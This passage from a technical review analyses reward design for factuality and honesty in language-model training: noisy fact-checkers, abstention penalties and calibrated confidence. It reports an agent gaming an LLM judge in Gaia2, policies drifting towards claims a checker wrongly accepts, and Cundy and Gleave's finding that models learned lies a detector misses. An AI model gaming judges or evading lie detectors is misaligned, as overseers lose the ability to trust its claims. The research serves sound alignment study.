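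The benefit shrinks if the two tools make the same mistakes, as language models often do. A second check of a different kind may work better. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to overwhelm a language-model judge with complicated output. Adding a separate check on the style of the output stopped this. That check addressed a weakness the developers had already seen, so its success is only weak evidence that a second check would catch weaknesses nobody has found.

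**Reliability-weighted credit.** *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to verdicts that don't seem to depend on the evidence. It splits the model's reasoning into facts and records which words each fact came from. A small fact-checking model scores each fact from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported). The system then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and scores the fact again. If the score hardly changes, it probably depended on something other than that sentence.

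Let Δ be the size of the change. The weight of the verdict is

w = σ((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the DPO loss. The value 0.16 is the median change on a calibration set. If A is the response's ordinary GRPO advantage and f is the fact's score, the words behind that fact get the advantage

(1 − w) · A + w · f · |A|

For instance, a good response with A = 1 might contain a fact with a score of −0.8. If removing the key sentence changes the score to −0.1, then Δ = 0.7 and w = 0.94, and the words that state the fact get an advantage of −0.69. Training then discourages those words while rewarding the rest of the response. If removing the sentence changes nothing, w is 0.31 and the advantage is +0.44, so the doubtful verdict only reduces the reward.

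In a pilot study with human labels, three fact-checking models were more accurate on verdicts that changed more when the key evidence was missing. With Qwen2.5-3B, the full system averaged 25.4 on four factuality benchmarks, compared with 23.2 for ordinary GRPO trained on the same data. Giving every verdict full weight, instead of weighting it by reliability, lowered the system's average to 24.4.

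Better handling of verdicts may not explain the whole improvement, because the full system also beat ordinary GRPO by 10 points on MATH-500, even though it trained on mathematics problems with standard GRPO and no factual scores. The system also adds a second pass of the checker for every fact and calls to GPT-4o to split each response into facts.

The weights should help when a checker accepts a claim because of its wording, or rejects one because it found no evidence. But they may undervalue good verdicts when several sentences support the same fact, since removing one of them changes the score little. They also don't protect against false sources. If a web page repeats a myth and the checker relies on it, removing the sentence that states the myth changes the score a lot, so the wrong verdict gets a high weight.

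## Abstention, confidence and the difference between truth and honesty

A fact-checking tool compares a claim with evidence. It has no access to what the model believes, so it cannot tell a lie from a sincere mistake. Even a perfect fact-checker is therefore a bad measure of honesty, which here means asserting what one believes. If a model's beliefs are right 70% of the time, the tool will reject 30% of its sincere claims, and it will also accept any true claim that the model believes is false.

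These verdicts are correct if the developer wants truth, but if the developer wants honesty, they are errors that come on top of the tool's own mistakes. Let a be the share of the model's sincere claims that are true and b the share of its insincere claims that are true. If the tool's error rates are constant, it accepts sincere claims more often than insincere ones by

J · (a − b)

On yes-or-no questions, a lie is the answer the model thinks is wrong, so a = 0.7 means b = 0.3. The gap is 0.4 with a perfect tool and 0.26 with the rough rates estimated earlier for VeriScore. Correcting the reward for the tool's errors restores the gap to 0.4 but cannot raise it further.

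The gap also varies by subject: it is 0.9 where the model is right 95% of the time and 0.1 where it is right 55% of the time. If the model shares a popular misconception and is right only 20% of the time, the gap is −0.6, and the reward favours answers that the model does not believe. A developer who wants true answers will welcome that, although the model may learn what the tool accepts without changing what it believes. To correct for this by claim type, a developer would need to know how accurate the model's beliefs are on each type, and the verdicts alone do not show what the model believes.

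### When a truth reward favours honesty

Rewarding truth can still make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a model has to answer a question and its confidence is calibrated, so that a share p of the answers it holds with confidence p are true. The tool accepts such an answer with probability ρ0 + J·p. If the tool's error rates are constant and J is positive, this probability is highest for the answer the model believes most. Giving that answer therefore earns the most reward on average, although the tool will sometimes reject it.

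This no longer holds when the error rates depend on the type of claim. In the earlier example of dates and anecdotes, the tool accepts 60% of false anecdotes. If the model's confidence in a date is p, the tool accepts that date with probability 0.05 + 0.80p, which exceeds 0.60 only if p is above 0.69. A model with 65% confidence in a date would therefore get more reward on average by telling an anecdote in which it has zero confidence than by giving the date.

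### Rewarding what the model already knows

Developers can try to bring the reward closer to honesty by tying it to the model's own knowledge. Li and colleagues do this for long answers. They sample eight answers to each prompt from the base model, split them into claims and check these against Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates and unimportant claims, and use the remaining supported claims as a checklist of facts that the base model can state. During training, one part of the reward measures how much of the checklist an answer covers and how often the answer contradicts it. The other part is the score from the small truthfulness model described earlier.

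The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. Precision is the share of claims that the evaluation found supported, and recall counts supported claims up to a target of 32. Both come from the LongWiki benchmark, and the win rate against the base model comes from the LongFact benchmark.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.66 | 0.44 | |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95% |
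| Truthfulness score only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 37% |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.55 | 95% |

The truthfulness score alone made the model cautious, so it made far fewer supported claims. The checklist alone produced fuller answers with slightly more errors. Combining the two raised precision by 12 percentage points without lowering recall.

The method still rewards truth more than honesty. A sincere claim counts against the model if Wikipedia refutes it and never reaches the checklist if Wikipedia does not cover it. A fact can reach the checklist after appearing in only one of the eight sampled answers, which is weak evidence that the model believes it. Li and colleagues use Wikipedia because a reward based only on the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. They describe the remaining conflict as "an explicit trade-off between honesty and correctness".

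### When answering pays

A model that does not know an answer can honestly say so. But if "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer, the model can only gain by guessing. Many developers therefore want a reward of +1 for an accepted answer, −λ for a rejected one and 0 for "I don't know".

If the tool accepts an answer with probability q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average. This is above zero when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Replacing q with ρ0 + J·p gives the confidence above which answering pays:

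p > ( λ/(1 + λ) − ρ0 ) / J

With a perfect tool, this threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.75 for λ = 3. Errors move it as follows:

| ρ0 | ρ1 | Threshold, λ = 1 | Threshold, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.69 | Never answer |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | Always answer | 0.43 |

False positives encourage guessing, and false negatives encourage abstention. When ρ0 is above λ/(1 + λ), answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even if the model is certain that its answer is false. When ρ1 is above 1/(1 + λ), answering has a lower expected reward than abstaining, even if the model is certain that its answer is true. For λ = 3, this second limit is 0.25, which is below VeriScore's estimated ρ1 of 0.32. A developer who used VeriScore and set a high penalty to suppress falsehoods could therefore end up with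 a model that never answers.

Constant errors can change the best policy once abstention is an option. A policy that must always answer only has to rank answers, and constant errors preserve the ranking. But abstaining has a fixed reward of 0, and constant errors can move an answer's noisy average reward from one side of 0 to the other.

For λ = 1, the abstention threshold equals the shifted threshold given earlier for classifiers trained on noisy labels. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) also covers other cut-offs. If the right cut-off is t with correct labels, it is ρ0 + J·t for probabilities learned from labels with constant error rates. A classifier's designer can adjust the cut-off for the noise, but a policy keeps using λ/(1 + λ), so the noise changes the real confidence it requires to answer.

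The same paper identifies the overall share of true examples as a cut-off that a developer can set without knowing the error rates. With noisy labels, the corresponding cut-off is the share of examples labelled true. If a tool accepts 60% of a policy's answers, a penalty of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 makes answering better than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above its average accuracy, whatever ρ0 and ρ1 are. Menon and colleagues prove that no other cut-off has this property for every kind of corruption they consider. The developer would have to measure the 60% before the model starts to abstain, because abstention changes which answers the tool checks.

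A penalty of λ = 1 also helps when error rates vary between claims. It sets the cut-off at one half, so the classifier guarantee from *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* applies to the choice between answering and abstaining, as long as each claim's two error rates are equal to each other and below one half.

### Restoring the threshold

A developer who knows the error rates can restore the intended threshold by correcting the verdict first and applying the penalty afterwards. The reward for an answer becomes (1 + λ)·r̂ − λ, where r̂ is the value from backward correction. With ρ0 = 0.05, ρ1 = 0.30 and λ = 1, an accepted answer gets 1.92 and a rejected one gets −1.15. At a confidence of 0.5, the tool accepts 37.5% of answers, and the average reward is

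0.375 × 1.92 − 0.625 × 1.15 = 0

up to rounding, so answering pays above 0.5 again. Group normalization does not cancel this correction, because "I don't know" stays at 0 while the other two values move. Since −1.15 is −0.6 times 1.92, the developer could get the same threshold by leaving the reward for accepted answers at 1 and lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.6.

Wrong estimates now change what the policy learns as well as the size of its updates. If the developer estimates ρ1 at 0.20 when it is 0.30, the penalty will be 0.74 instead of 0.6, and answering will have a higher expected reward than abstaining only above a confidence of 0.58.

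One penalty also cannot suit several types of claim. With λ = 1, the threshold for dates in the earlier example is 0.56, but stating any anecdote has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even if the model's confidence in it is zero. A penalty of 3.4 would bring the threshold for anecdotes to 0.5 but raise the threshold for dates to 0.91. The model would then withhold many dates in which it has fairly high confidence.

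GRPO can also cancel the effect of setting the penalty to a value other than 1, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of four responses abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +1.73 if the tool accepts it and −1.73 if the tool rejects it, whether the penalty is 1 or 3. In such groups, the policy learns to answer whenever the tool is more likely to accept the answer than reject it. Dr. GRPO preserves the penalty because it subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

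Abstention can also become permanent. If every response in a group is "I don't know", the group produces no update, so once a model has stopped answering a question, further training on that question will not teach it to start again.

### Evidence from TruthRL

The three-valued reward has worked well in practice when the checker was good. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it with λ = 1 and GRPO. The training data was CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages, and a language model compared each answer with a reference answer. The paper also varied s, the reward for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the tool's probability of accepting the answer is above (1 + s)/2. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent of questions.

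| Reward for abstaining | Acceptance probability needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model abstained more often when abstaining earned a higher reward, as the formula predicts, and almost never abstained when it earned as little as a wrong answer. The sizes of the changes fit the theory less closely. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so about 63% of the lost answers were correct, which is between the two thresholds of 0.50 and 0.75. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 removed mostly wrong answers. Only about 13% of the lost answers were correct, fewer than the thresholds suggest. These figures are rough because they compare separately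 trained models.

The model seems to abstain mainly when it lacks knowledge, which is what honesty requires. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time and got the rest wrong. Models trained by imitation or with the two-valued reward got nearly all of these questions wrong. The overall results were similar with three language models as judges, although all three used the same reference answers and would share any errors in them.

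Replacing the checker had a much larger effect than changing the reward for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues trained a model with a simple rule-based verifier, its share of wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but its truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, was −3.6. The model therefore gave almost no correct answers and abstained on about 96% of the questions.

The paper attributes the difference to the language model's better handling of partly correct answers and subtle errors. It does not report either verifier's error rates, but a high ρ1 would explain the collapse. Rules often reject a correct answer because of its wording, and with λ = 1, answering never earns a higher expected reward than abstaining once ρ1 exceeds 0.5.

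A much lower false-negative rate might be enough to make the model always abstain. Before training, about 53% of its answers were correct. If the rules accepted no wrong answers but rejected 6% of correct ones, they would accept just under half of all answers. A policy that had not yet learned to tell easy questions from hard ones would then get more reward by always abstaining. Once it did, most groups would contain only abstentions and produce no updates. Nobody has tested this explanation. Testing it would require injecting false negatives at known rates.

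Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention only on questions the model could not answer correctly. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was correct. On those questions, abstaining earned +1 and any other response earned −1. This lowered the truthfulness score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

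This way of finding unknown questions is also sensitive to false positives. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers independently, it will accept at least one of 256 wrong answers 92% of the time, so most unknown questions would count as known. A stricter rule, such as requiring several accepted answers, would be less sensitive to such errors.

### Leaving claims out of long answers

In a long answer, a model can abstain on a single claim by leaving it out. If each claim earns +1 when the tool accepts it and −λ when the tool rejects it, the probability of acceptance above which a claim is worth including is the same for every claim. If the reward is instead the fraction of claims accepted, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when its probability of acceptance is above the average for the rest of the answer. This threshold rises as the other claims become more likely to be accepted,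 which encourages the model to keep only its safest claims.

*Only Say What You Know* uses supervised training, not a reward, to teach a model to judge which parts of its reasoning to trust and leave the rest out of its answer. The method first labels each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable by applying the threshold described earlier to VeriScore's verdicts. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps. The model learns to write the reasoning, the reliability labels and the rewritten answer. Smaller models also learn from a larger model that has had the same training.

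With this training, three Qwen3 models wrote final answers that were 56% to 63% shorter. As the earlier comparison of factuality rewards showed, they also scored higher than models trained with reinforcement learning. Switching labels from unreliable to reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter.

Errors in VeriScore can therefore teach a model to withhold things it knows. Suppose a step contains five true claims and counts as reliable if VeriScore accepts at least four. If VeriScore rejects each true claim independently at the estimated rate ρ1 of 32%, the step would pass only 49% of the time. In the other cases, GPT-5 would cut or weaken true content in the training answer. If VeriScore makes more of these errors on obscure subjects, the model will learn to say less about them even when it is right.

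VeriScore also graded the results, so some of the gain may come from learning which claims VeriScore accepts. That is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the method also beat the other approaches on PopQA and GPQA, where each question has a known answer.

Models trained to refuse whole questions did badly in the same comparison. Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 65.6 to 30.2. But an answer with no supported claims scores 0, so an honest "I don't know" scores the same as an answer whose claims are all false. A metric that penalized false claims might rank the methods differently.

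### Reported confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can give an answer and state how confident it is. According to Wei and colleagues, the RLCR method rewards this with v − (c − v)², where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If v comes from a noisy tool that accepts the answer with probability q, the average of the squared term is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when c = q. The model therefore learns to report q, which equals ρ0 + J·p, instead of its real confidence p. With ρ0 = 0.05 and ρ1 = 0.30, a model learns to report 0.70 when it is certain its answer is true and 0.05 when it is certain its answer is false. If the rates are constant and known, users can recover the real confidence as (c − ρ0)/J. If the rates vary by type of claim, the same report can reflect different levels of real confidence. In the example of dates and anecdotes,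 a report of 0.60 could mean 69% confidence in a date or no confidence in an anecdote.

### Lie detectors in training

A lie detector comes closer to testing honesty than a fact-checker does, because it looks for signs of deception in the model itself. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or just better at avoiding detection. They built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with background facts, a question about them, a truthful response and a deceptive response that contradicts the facts. The model can see the facts, so a contradiction is more likely to be a lie than a gap in its knowledge.

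The detector is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations. The researchers used it when labelling the rest of the data, scoring truthful responses 1, detected lies −1 and undetected lies 2. The score of 2 represents human raters who prefer a pleasing lie when they do not notice it. The researchers then turned the scores into preferences between responses and trained Llama-3.1-8B on those preferences with GRPO or DPO.

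With GRPO, the outcome depended strongly on the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. Models trained with a sensitive detector became mostly honest. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the models lied on the great majority of prompts, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies.

Random errors would not explain a change at that level. If the detector catches a share d of lies at random, a lie scores 2 − 3d on average, which is more than the 1 for a truthful response only if d is below one third. The change came when d was about twice that, which suggests that the policy moved towards lies the detector tends to miss, just as a policy can drift towards falsehoods a fact-checker accepts.

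The KL penalty also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of responses were undetected lies when the penalty's weight β was below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. Wei and colleagues used β = 0.001, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did for their larger model. The rewards are on different scales, so the β values are not directly comparable, but such a small penalty probably does little to stop a model from exploiting a checker's errors.

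DPO models lied in less than 25% of cases at realistic detector sensitivity, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave think this is because DPO learns from fixed pairs of responses and cannot try new ones to see which score well. The same limitation hurt DPO in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, where it scored 6.8 for truthfulness, compared with 37.2 for GRPO. An algorithm that explores follows the reward more closely, which helps when the checker is good but does harm when the policy can find weaknesses in the checker.

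Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms with little exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training. They tested one dataset, using models of up to 8 billion parameters that already had some honesty training. They measured lying with GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Detectors that read activations get more accurate as models grow, so larger models may be easier to monitor, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.
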